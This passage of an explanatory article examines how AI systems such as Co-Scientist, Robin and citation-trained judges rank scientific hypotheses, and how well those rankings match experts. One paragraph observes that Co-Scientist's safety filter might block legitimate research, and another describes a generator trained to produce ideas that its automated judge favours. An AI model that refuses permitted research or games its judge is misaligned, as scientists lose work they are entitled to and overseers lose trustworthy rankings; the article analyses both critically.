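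Rubrics address a different problem: people and models understand the same word differently. The kidney laboratory could use one to specify in advance that delaying dialysis by ten years counts as stopping the disease. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, wrote a rubric for the experts who rated their system's output. Experts had to give the lowest novelty rating to an exact copy of an earlier experiment and a low rating to a minor variation on an existing proposal. An expert who would otherwise have called a minor variation "novel" therefore knew to rate it low.

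### From a plain-language request to a configuration

Co-Scientist, the Google system that Pertl used, takes its instructions almost entirely in words. The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, February 2025) described it, and the *Nature* paper followed in May 2026. In both papers, the system ran on Gemini 2.0, a language model that Google has since improved on. Co-Scientist divides the work among *agents*, each of which is the same model with its own instructions and task.

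A scientist first describes a research goal. The description can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and it can include the limits of a particular laboratory. The system then reduces the goal to a short configuration that lists preferences, attributes and constraints.

The preprint gives an example about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The scientist asked for a new hypothesis on how a chemical change to a protein in the nuclear pore, the gateway to a cell's nucleus, might cause the disease. The request also called for a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. From this, Co-Scientist derived:

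- **Preferences:** a novel hypothesis, with a detailed explanation of the mechanism
- **Attributes:** novelty and feasibility
- **Constraints:** the hypothesis should be correct and should be novel

This configuration is vague for something that steers the whole run. It contains no weights, so it doesn't specify how much feasibility to give up for more novelty. It lists novelty both as an attribute, which a hypothesis can have more or less of, and as a constraint, which a hypothesis either meets or fails. No filter can enforce "should be correct", because the experiment is meant to test whether the hypothesis is correct. At most, the filter can remove hypotheses with visible errors.

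The system then inserts the goal and the preferences into the agents' instructions. For example, the instructions for one agent that writes new hypotheses include the preferences under the heading "Criteria for a robust hypothesis". The preferences therefore influence both what the system generates and what it keeps, and a scientist can change these values by editing a few words.

If the scientist specifies nothing else, Co-Scientist applies five default criteria:

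- **Alignment:** the hypothesis fits the scientist's goal, preferences and constraints.
- **Plausibility:** it has no obvious flaws, and it states and justifies any conflict with established knowledge.
- **Novelty:** it goes beyond summarising what others have published.
- **Testability:** an experiment could check it within the limits that the scientist set.
- **Safety:** it would not enable unsafe, unethical or harmful research.

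None of the five covers how much good a true hypothesis would do. A hypothesis about a better dose and one about a cure could rate equally well on all of them, unless the scientist's goal makes clear that a cure matters more. The developers asked their human experts to rate impact, so they evidently considered it important. A laboratory that wants benefit to affect the ranking should say so in the request.

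Safety is the clearest hard constraint. According to the preprint, the system rejects research goals that it classes as unsafe. If a safe goal leads to a hypothesis that looks unsafe, the system excludes it from the ranking whatever its novelty score, stops developing it and does not show it to the user. The developers tested the system on 1,200 deliberately dangerous goals across 40 topics, and it passed every check. This test only measures whether the system misses dangerous goals, so a filter that rejected every goal would also have passed. Measuring how much legitimate work the constraint blocks would require testing harmless goals that sound dangerous, such as vaccine research on a lethal virus.

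### Reviews that discard

A reviewing agent first checks each new hypothesis for correctness, quality, novelty and safety. This quick review uses no web search and is meant to discard bad hypotheses with little compute. Hypotheses that pass get a full review, in which the agent searches the literature and checks the reasoning against it.

Further reviews look for less obvious problems. One breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately. Another goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to find where it could fail. A third assesses whether the hypothesis explains odd results in earlier papers better than existing theories do.

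One of the ALS hypotheses was that stress on a cell alters two proteins in the nuclear pore, which then trap a protein called TDP-43 and block traffic into and out of the nucleus. Co-Scientist listed the assumptions behind this, including that stress alters such proteins and that the two proteins bind to TDP-43. It also criticized the hypothesis for giving no strong reason why the damage should fall mainly on motor neurons. If an assumption is false, the agent has to judge whether the main idea depends on it. If it doesn't, the system can repair the hypothesis later.

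Gottweis and colleagues measured how much the search contributes. They gave the reviewing agent ideas that other scientists had already published, which should score low for novelty. The agent's average novelty score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Search also raised the average correctness score for the ideas, which were known to be correct, from 7.4 to 8.46.

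This matters because the quick review works without search. Letting old ideas through does little harm, since the full review can catch them. Underrating correct ideas is worse, because a hypothesis that the quick review discards never gets a full review. A laboratory can't tell from average scores how often this happens, but it could estimate the rate by sending a random sample of discarded hypotheses to full review.

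Even with search, a single review is a fairly weak guide to the truth. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the reviewing agent's scores had an area under the curve of 0.651, compared with 0.643 without search. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer at random, the agent would score the right one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The developers used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this test, and newer models may well do better.

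### A chess rating for hypotheses

The hypotheses that survive review enter a tournament. In each match, an *automated judge* (a model that scores or compares hypotheses in place of a human expert) picks the better of two. Co-Scientist turns the results into a ranking with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised to rate chess players.

Elo ratings work by comparing each result with what the ratings predicted. If two hypotheses have ratings *a* and *b*, the expected score of the first is:

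*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))

The expected score is the predicted chance of winning. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and about 0.91 for a hypothesis that is 400 points ahead. After the match, the first hypothesis gets a new rating:

new *a* = *a* + *K* × (*result* − *E*)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the step size *K* controls how far one match can move a rating. Co-Scientist starts every hypothesis at 1,200. When two new hypotheses meet, each has an expected score of 0.5. With a step size of 32, a common choice in chess, the winner rises by 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. If the winner had instead beaten a hypothesis rated 1,400, its expected score would have been 0.24 and it would have gained about 24 points.

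The kidney laboratory's 10,000 hypotheses form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Playing a match for every pair would take about 579 days at one second per match, so the system has to choose which matches to hold. If each hypothesis played ten matches, the tournament would need only 50,000 matches, or 0.1% of the pairs.

Co-Scientist favours matches between similar hypotheses and prioritises those that are new or highly ranked. It compares highly ranked hypotheses more carefully, by simulating a debate of several rounds between scientists, while lower-ranked ones get a single quick comparison. Focusing on the top hypotheses makes sense if the aim is to put the top 50 in the right order, but a good hypothesis that loses its first few matches will have fewer chances to recover, and those losses come from the less careful kind of comparison. The schedule also reflects the builder's view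 of false rejections, and it isn't part of the criteria that the scientist wrote.

The system also uses the tournament's results to generate new hypotheses. One agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and each new version enters the tournament as a separate competitor, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to every agent's instructions for the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the post that announced the *Nature* paper, most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses.

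### Where a scientist can step in

A scientist can rewrite the goal after seeing the first hypotheses, restrict the system to a chosen set of papers, or enter her own hypotheses, which compete in the tournament on the same terms. She can also review individual hypotheses, and the system uses her reviews to rank and revise them. At the end, she gets a ranked list with a summary and chooses what to test.

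This takes little time. Gottweis and colleagues report that in a search for drug combinations against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and that the final review and selection took about three hours.

Scientists can also add numerical constraints. In a broader search for existing drugs that might also treat cancer, the team had Co-Scientist consider 2,300 drugs, approved for all kinds of conditions, against 33 types of cancer (34 in the *Nature* paper), which makes more than 75,000 pairs. They kept only pairs with a review score of at least 4 out of 5 and a score of at least 0.99 in the Cancer Dependency Map, a database that estimates how likely it is that a cancer's cells need a particular gene to survive. Gottweis and colleagues call the database score a sanity check that is unlikely to predict whether a drug will work,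 but the cut-off would exclude a pair with an excellent review and a database score of 0.95. That may be acceptable when the list is far too long, but it is a very strict way to use a sanity check.

### What a rising rating proves

The developers had to show that a high Elo rating means a good hypothesis. The preprint reports a test on GPQA diamond, the hardest part of a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The team gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and checked its rated answers against the answer key. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. The main text of the *Nature* paper does not repeat this figure.

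This is evidence that the tournament can favour true answers over false ones. But experts already know the answer to each question, so the test doesn't show whether the tournament can pick out hypotheses worth testing.

Open problems have no known answers to check hypotheses against. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided the hypotheses for each into ten groups by when the system had produced them. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest. The rise had not levelled off, which the team takes as a sign that more computing time would bring further improvement.

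The rise is weak evidence of quality, because the system assigns the ratings itself. An Elo rating only compares a hypothesis with others in the same tournament. In the standard formula, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average stays at 1,200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. Even if all 10,000 were nonsense, some would still end up rated well above the rest.

The system also wrote later hypotheses with the judge's past criticisms in its instructions, an advantage that earlier ones lacked. Later hypotheses could win because they are better science or because they fit the judge's criteria more closely, and the ratings would rise either way. Gottweis and colleagues repeatedly note that the ratings do not rest on independent ground truth, and they warn that the measure may favour qualities that don't match scientists' preferences or accuracy.

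Seven biomedical experts set 15 difficult goals and supplied their own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings than the guesses, but this more striking result calls for the same caution because Co-Scientist's judge decided the matches.

Human judgements are more informative. For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had set them compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other AI models without knowing which was which. They ranked the four from 1 (best) to 4 and rated each for novelty and impact out of 5. Co-Scientist came first on all three measures, with an average rank of 2.36, a novelty rating of 3.64 and an impact rating of 3.09. The preprint and the *Nature* paper give the same figures.

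The "most preferred" system led by only a small margin. Its average rank was 2.36, and the expected average would have been 2.5 if the experts had ranked the outputs at random. Over 11 goals, that difference adds up to about one and a half places. Unless there were ties, the other three systems averaged about 2.55. The impact rating of 3.09 is barely above the middle of the scale, although the novelty rating is clearly better. The developers rightly say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

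They also asked four language models to do the ranking. Three of the four put Co-Scientist first in the preprint, which used 11 goals, and all four did in the *Nature* paper, which used 15. Independent tests are needed to show whether such judges generally agree with experts.

### Gary Peltz's two drugs

Gary Peltz, who studies liver disease at Stanford, wanted to find existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind recounts in its essay that he chose two drugs based on his reading and decades of experience, while Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and also promoted the regrowth of liver cells.

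The comparison involves only five drugs. If exactly two of them work and chance decided who picked which, both would be among Co-Scientist's three in 3 of the 10 possible arrangements, or 30% of the time. One specialist on one disease also can't represent experts in general, and the account comes from the company that built the system. Peltz is a co-author of both Co-Scientist papers, though he had little reason to make his own choices look bad.

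According to the preprint, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's fifteen top-ranked hypotheses for the liver study, each concerning a different target. The team then tested four drugs against these targets, and drugs for two of the three targets worked. Without tests of the other twelve hypotheses, we cannot tell how much of the success was due to the ranking and how much to the experts' choices.

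A case from Imperial College London comes closer to testing the ranking itself. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance get into many species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces attach to the tails of different viruses. Co-Scientist received a one-page description and two earlier papers. Two days later it returned five explanations, with the correct one ranked first. However, a random order of the same five would have put it first one time in five.

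### Robin lets experiments revise the list

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Co-Scientist. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers, Robin runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and helped identify possible treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. One was a drug nobody had previously proposed for the disease.

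Robin and Co-Scientist both use a language model to compare candidates in pairs, but they differ mainly in how they turn the results into a ranking. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which change after every match, so the order of the matches can affect them. Robin fits a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the strengths that best explain all the results together, so the order makes no difference. Both methods use essentially the same formula to predict the winner of a match, and neither can correct the ranking if the language model favors the wrong qualities.

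Robin also goes further into the laboratory stage. People run the experiments, an agent called Finch analyses the data, and the results inform the next round of hypotheses. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts who worked on the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. The experiments give Robin a source of correction that a tournament of arguments lacks. If a drug has no effect in a dish, that result counts against the idea behind it, however well the idea did in debate. But experiments correct only the factual part of a ranking. If the request names the wrong goal, they will provide better evidence about how to reach that goal without correcting the goal itself.

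### What written instructions leave out

Scientists use many criteria that they have never put into words. Google DeepMind acknowledges that language models lack *tacit knowledge*, the craft that researchers build up through years of practice and failure, such as how to get a difficult cell line to grow. Only the part that someone can describe can go into "skills", which are short text files of task instructions for an agent.

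A related gap is knowledge of failed experiments. Journals publish fewer negative results than positive ones, but experienced scientists remember which approaches failed and use this when deciding what to try. Gottweis and colleagues list limited access to negative results among their system's weaknesses. A kidney specialist may mark down a hypothesis because she knows two laboratories gave up on it, and telling a system to value plausibility will not give it that information.

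People think of other criteria only when a particular case calls for them. Co-Scientist wrote up some of its cancer proposals as grant applications, and six cancer specialists rated 78 of them, mostly favourably. Another oncologist had already removed proposals that looked clinically implausible. One of these concerned pamidronate, a drug linked to better outcomes in patients whose cancer has spread to the bones. The oncologist excluded it because the benefit came mainly from preventing fractures and other bone complications, not from any effect on the tumour. Someone writing a request would probably not think to include that rule before seeing the proposal. Gottweis and colleagues accept that this screening may partly explain the good ratings.

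A sensible rule can also turn out badly in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the kidney laboratory requires that every hypothesis be testable in its mice, to avoid expensive trials. The rule would discard the idea that a common painkiller speeds up the disease in people with a certain gene, even if the staff could check it in existing patient records in an afternoon. They would gladly make an exception, but only if they knew about the hypothesis. Co-Scientist lets scientists revise their goal after seeing some results, which helps with bad hypotheses that get through but much less with good ones that a rule has removed.

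Conflicts between criteria are harder still. Scientists want hypotheses that fit what is known and are also new. Google DeepMind notes that agents tuned for caution tend towards familiar ideas, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. The leukaemia experiments hint at this trade-off. When the team allowed drugs with earlier evidence, three of the five they tested inhibited cancer cells. When they required drugs with no earlier evidence for that disease, only one of three showed clear activity. These numbers are far too small to establish the pattern, but it is to be expected, because earlier evidence makes a drug both more likely to work and less novel.

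If nobody specifies how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another, the judge decides this in each match, and its choices may be inconsistent. Suppose it picks the hypothesis that is better on more criteria. Hypothesis X scores 3 for novelty, 2 for plausibility and 1 for testability. Y scores 2, 1 and 3, and Z scores 1, 3 and 2. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each time by two criteria to one. Elo ratings give each hypothesis a single number and cannot represent this cycle, so which of the three ranks highest may depend on which matches the system held.

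Fixed weights would break the circle. With equal weights the three tie, and a little extra weight on novelty puts X first. But the staff would have to specify the weights, and few scientists could say whether novelty matters 1.2 or 1.5 times as much as testability, though many could compare X and Y and say at once which they would rather test.

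## How can a system learn values from people's choices?

A program can learn a scientist's values from a few hundred of her choices between pairs of hypotheses. It can work out scores that match those choices, then score hypotheses that nobody has read. Researchers call a program trained this way to predict people's preferences a *reward model*.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) surveys 172 papers on matching AI systems to human values. It reports that people are bad at turning their preferences into explicit statements or numbers and struggle to express values except through concrete examples. A choice between two hypotheses is one such example.

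### From choices to scores

Robin ranks its candidates by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a language model's verdicts. The same method works when a person gives the verdicts. Each item has a score, *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*A − *s*B)))

Suppose hypothesis A scores 1.5 and hypothesis B scores 0.7. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the scientist chooses A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. This is the Elo formula in different units, where a gap of 0.8 equals about 139 points.

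Training infers the scores from the choices. For each recorded choice, the program calculates a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the chosen item. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if she picks A and 1.17 if she picks B. The program adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible, so choices with a low predicted probability change the scores the most.

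To score hypotheses she has never compared, the program needs a neural network that computes a score from a hypothesis's description. Training adjusts the network instead of a list of separate scores. If she keeps choosing existing drugs over new compounds, the network will probably give other existing drugs high scores.

A network trained on a researcher's choices may learn to favour existing drugs for the wrong reason. She might choose them for their safety record, while the network learns to favour them because they are cheap to test. Both explanations fit her choices, and they predict different choices only when a hypothesis is cheap to test but dangerous. McKinlay and colleagues note that behaviour alone may not reveal enough about values. They cite an experiment by Siebert and colleagues in which a program estimated how people ranked their values, using both their choices and their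 stated reasons. The program did slightly better with both than with the reasons alone, so it is worth asking people what they chose and why.

Like Elo ratings, these scores only compare items with one another, so the laboratory would have to set the cut-off some other way.

### Thirty-five chemists at Novartis

Medicinal chemists help decide which molecules a drug company makes and tests next, relying partly on intuition that takes years to build. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to capture that intuition in a model. Over several months, 35 chemists at the Swiss company Novartis judged pairs of molecules, giving more than 5,000 answers about which of the two they would follow up in an imagined early screening campaign. The question was deliberately vague so that they would answer quickly and from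 instinct.

Earlier projects had asked chemists to rate molecules on a scale. People who rate things tend to start from a reference value and adjust it, so one chemist's 6 may mean the same as another's 8. An earlier study at Merck needed many ratings of each molecule to get a reliable average. Asking chemists to choose between two molecules avoids the scale, but one molecule wins even when both are terrible. After a first trial round, the Novartis chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic. The team then filtered such molecules out.

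Choung and colleagues ran two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, to find out whether the chemists agreed enough for a model to learn anything. Everyone in a round saw the same 200 pairs of molecules, plus 20 repeats to test their consistency. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, which means that two chemists picked the same molecule roughly 70% and 66% of the time if both answers were about equally common. On the repeated pairs, kappa between the chemists' first and second choices was about 0.6.

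This much disagreement limits how often any model can match the chemists' choices. By the same calculation, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match an individual chemist at most about 82% of the time at the first round's level of agreement, and 78% at the second's.

The main study drew on about 1.8 million molecules, which form some 1.7 trillion pairs, so the team had to choose which pairs to show the chemists. They used *active learning*, in which the model's uncertainty determines what to ask next. After every 1,000 answers, they took a large random sample of pairs and had the model predict each pair's score gap 100 times, randomly switching off a fifth of the network's units each time. They then sent the chemists the pairs whose predicted gaps varied most.

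If the gap comes out near 0.8 in all 100 runs, an answer will teach the model little. The same is true if the gap is always near 0, because the model already scores the two molecules as equally good. But if it ranges from −2 to 3, the runs differ on which molecule scores higher, and an answer helps a lot. The team also limited how many pairs could come from the same groups of similar molecules, since otherwise the questions might have clustered around one kind of molecule that the model scored inconsistently.

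The model's area under the curve rose from 0.60 with 1,000 answers to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the study ended. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the score isn't the share of choices the model predicted correctly.

Choung and colleagues found that the scores correlated only weakly with standard measures of molecules, so the model had learned something those measures don't capture. It gave bad scores to some molecules that the company's rule-based filters had let through, for example because they were too complex or too flexible. The scores could also steer a molecule generator, but the team had to stop the search before the scores became extreme, because the generator then began to produce odd and even invalid molecules.

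By the time of publication, Novartis was using the model to screen large sets of molecules without anyone examining them by hand. But the study measured how well the model predicts chemists' choices, and chemists can all make the same mistakes. It didn't test whether the molecules the model favoured made better drugs.

### Knowing chemistry without sharing the chemists' taste

Without such training, a language model can know a lot of chemistry and still predict chemists' choices poorly. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, gave several models 1,000 of the Novartis pairs and the same question. The models often matched the chemists' choices no better than random guessing, although the best ones beat every human chemist in the study on questions of chemical fact and reasoning.

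The models date from about 2024 and read each molecule as a line of text, and a vague question gave them few clues about what Novartis chemists look for. Newer models may do better. Still, the laboratory should not assume that a well-informed model told to "pick the better hypothesis" will make the same choices as its staff. Mirza and colleagues suggest training models on chemists' preferences.

### Citations as votes

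Collecting five thousand answers from experts takes months, but scientists have already made hundreds of millions of related choices by citing some papers and ignoring others. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these choices as training data. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and impact as a paper's expected number of citations.

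The training data came from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. Each pair consisted of two papers from the same subfield and a similar date, where one had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them from physics.

The model Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it predicts has more citations. It chooses between them directly, without calculating a Bradley–Terry score. During training, it answers each question several times, and the program reinforces the correct answers.

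The test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. Tong and colleagues report *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the favoured item. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so a judge guessing at random each time would score 25%. The table gives the results for the larger version of Scientific Judge, which has 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded.

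| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30B model before training | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Scientific Judge (30B) | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |

Scientific Judge's overall lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck. Its 13-point gain from training is much more convincing. That gain also held on papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, where it scored 83.1%.

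These results come from comparing published papers that ended up far apart, which is easier than the kidney laboratory's task. A published abstract usually includes the researchers' findings, which an untested hypothesis doesn't have. The laboratory also needs to separate the 50th-best hypothesis from the 51st, and tests on pairs with wide gaps don't measure how well a judge would do that.

### What citations reward besides worth

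Tong and colleagues defend citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But a citation isn't always a verdict, since researchers also cite papers because they used the software, wanted a convenient review of the field, were asked to by a referee or think the paper is wrong. A famous author's paper also gets noticed sooner, and a heavily cited paper is easier to find.

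Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. A modest result about a common kidney disease has thousands of potential citers, while a cure for a rare one might have fifty. Comparing papers within a subfield removes only part of this difference, because some topics in a subfield have far more researchers than others. One of the judge's published explanations lists "citation momentum" among the reasons for choosing a paper, which is sensible for predicting citations but a poor reason to test a hypothesis.

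Tong and colleagues checked for some of these influences by comparing papers linked to the same academic or closely matched in topic. The trained models still beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 points, so famous names and broad topics can't explain the whole gain. The judge also predicted which of two machine-learning papers had received better scores from peer reviewers (88.5% accuracy) and which papers had attracted more attention online (86.3%). The three measures may all partly reflect real quality, but they may also reflect a preference for fashionable problems and clear abstracts, and these tests cannot separate the two.

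Tong and colleagues list as a limitation that some papers go unnoticed for years before they become influential. A judge trained on citation counts would learn to rank such papers low, although a laboratory may want its filter to find just these early, neglected ideas.

### Training a generator to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers, the generator wrote several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was its share of wins, so an idea that beat five of seven rivals would earn 5/7, or 0.71. Training made the generator more likely to write ideas like those that earned high rewards. The judge was the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version, which had scored 77.3% on the main test.

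Three large language models then decided by majority vote whether the trained generator's ideas had more potential impact than its ideas from before training. The larger generator won 81.5% of these comparisons. When the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the generator still won 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with a language model as the judge, and teaching that judge from citations added 8.5 points.

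Scientific Thinker's ideas won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2's, 58.5% with GLM-5's and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro's. Language models judged the comparisons, and nobody has tested any of the ideas in a laboratory. The result shows that a generator can learn to produce ideas that such judges favour. If the judge favours fashionable ideas, the generator learns to produce those too, and the filter then receives hypotheses already written to suit it.

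### Whose values does the filter learn?

Medicinal chemists can look for different things. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian and colleagues, 2012) describes separate models of individual chemists' choices among molecular fragments. One chemist chose mainly by size, favouring larger fragments, and another mainly by polarity. A filter trained on one chemist's choices would reproduce them, so filters trained on these two chemists could produce very different shortlists from the same candidates.

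The Novartis model reflects the combined choices of a panel of chemists. In the main study, Choung and colleagues never showed the same pair of molecules to two chemists, and they treated all the answers as if one person had given them. This let them cover far more molecules, but it means the model can't be used to find where the chemists disagreed. A field's citations reflect the choices of a much larger group, but only people who write papers are included, and those who write many have more influence.

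The kidney laboratory could train its filter on the director's choices, on the whole staff's or on the literature. Patients would have no say in any of these. They might rank a treatment for exhaustion above one that slightly slows the loss of kidney function. If someone wrote the hypotheses in plain language, patients could easily compare pairs too. McKinlay and colleagues found that research on value alignment concentrates on the developers and users of AI systems. They also cite the warning that when a small group determines the values in a powerful system, people who do not share those values have to live with the consequences. This problem is small for one laboratory's filter, but it would be large if thousands of laboratories bought the same filter from one company.

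### The case against copying behaviour

Rodemann and colleagues object on statistical grounds to training AI on observed human behaviour, at least before anyone has used and inspected the system. Samples rarely represent the people who matter, some influences on behaviour go unrecorded, and people tend to favour whichever option they see first or last. Unlike ordinary sampling error, these biases do not shrink as the sample grows. In citation data, for example, 720,341 pairs of published papers contain no more information about unpublished ideas than 1,000 pairs would.

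They also worry that people react to the systems that learn from them. If many laboratories adopted a judge trained on citations, scientists would pursue the hypotheses it ranked highly, publish on them and cite one another. The next judge would be trained on those citations, which would seem to confirm the first judge's rankings.

People also make choices that break rules they accept. Almost everyone agrees that preferences should be *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Yet in experiments people often violate this rule, especially with many options. Rodemann and colleagues argue that this happens because people lose track, and that an AI that copies their choices also copies the mistake.

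Their alternative is *prescriptive* alignment, in which people first agree on explicit principles that the system must follow. They describe a method by Jansen and colleagues that skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. If a scientist prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the program records that she prefers X to Z. Fifty hypotheses form 1,225 pairs, but if her preferences are always consistent in this way, she can rank them all with at most 237 well-chosen comparisons. But the program never checks the preferences it infers. Novartis chemists sometimes reversed their own choices on repeated pairs, and with this method one careless answer could misplace several hypotheses.

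Rodemann and colleagues take their evidence from text generation, where they compared two ways of choosing words from the same language model. The first scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the second scored higher on a measure that rewards coherence and variety. Human readers found the second method's text more coherent in 66% of comparisons and more fluent in 59%. The experiment shows that imitating what people produce can miss what they want. But the researchers used people's choices to decide which text was better, and reward models learn from the same kind of evidence.

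The replies that Rodemann and colleagues consider are about performance. Training on human feedback has made language models better at well-defined tasks such as summarising, and has let smaller models do the work of larger ones. A better reply, at least for a hypothesis filter, is that principles such as transitivity constrain a ranking's form but not its content. If a ranking is transitive, so is its reverse. Somebody has to supply the content, and scientists can't write all of it down, which is why the system learns from their choices.

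The two approaches also combine easily. The Novartis model already corrects any circular preferences in the chemists' choices, because a Bradley–Terry model, like Elo ratings, cannot represent them. The laboratory could add hard constraints on safety, learn the rest from comparisons and then inspect what the model has learned. Choung and colleagues did something like this last step when they listed the molecular fragments that their model scored best and worst. Rodemann and colleagues support such corrections to a trained model and warn that a system might fail to serve people's needs if it ignores their behaviour entirely.

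### When the people disagree

A group's choices can be inconsistent even when each member's choices are consistent. If three staff members each judged X, Y and Z from the earlier example by a different one of the three criteria, their majority votes would form the same cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no voting rule based on rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank one option above another if everyone does, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person's ranking.

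One way around the theorem is to remove a hypothesis only if everybody ranks some other hypothesis above it. Nobody could object to these removals, but they may be too few. If three people ranked the laboratory's 10,000 hypotheses in unrelated orders, about 49 would remain on average, few enough to read in the time available. With five people, about 430 would remain. Real colleagues' rankings would agree more, so their lists would be shorter. The 49 would still include each person's favourite, even if both of the others ranked it last.

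Another way is to record how strongly people feel, which a ranking leaves out. Rodemann and colleagues suggest collecting signs of preference strength while people make their choices. For instance, a scientist who answers quickly may have a strong preference, but may also just be impatient. The laboratory would then have to decide whether one person's strong preference counts as much as another's, which it can't determine by measurement.

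Pooling everyone's choices in one Bradley–Terry model, as Novartis did, avoids these questions by treating disagreement between people as if each person were unsure. A score gap of 0.8 in favour of A can mean that each scientist would pick A 69% of the time, or that 69% of them would always pick A. The difference matters when a filter cuts the list. Suppose seven of the ten staff always prefer safe improvements to existing drugs and three always prefer long shots at a cure. The pooled model scores the improvements about 0.85 higher. If there are at least 50 improvements, they fill the shortlist, leaving out all the long shots that the other three staff prefer.

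The laboratory could instead train a model for each group and give 35 places to the first group and 15 to the second. But a model trained on only three people's choices would need far more answers from each person than the Novartis chemists gave, or it would predict their choices less well. Those chemists gave about 143 answers each, and the pooled model needed all of them to reach 0.74.

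## How well do automated rankings match experts and experiments?

A ranking can agree with experts, as the Novartis model's was meant to, or it can place the hypotheses that succeed in tests at the top. These two rankings differ whenever the experts are wrong. Most of the evidence concerns agreement with experts, because rating a hypothesis takes minutes and testing it can take years.

### Scientists rate hypotheses drawn from their own papers

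Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest comparison of this kind, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (also titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*). They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a language model to extract each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. They used a similarity check to screen out background text that gave away the paper's own hypotheses.

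Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. Only 6,749 (6%) of the 112,101 scientists invited took part, but they resembled the rest in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. A comprehension test and the removal of careless answers left 25,139 complete sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

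The team gave the same instructions to the scientists and to three automated judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. On every dimension, each judge's ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.35, a judge's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

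The judges' scores also bunched in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes barely helped. If almost all of the kidney laboratory's 10,000 hypotheses score 6 or 7 out of 9, tiny differences will decide which 50 reach the staff.

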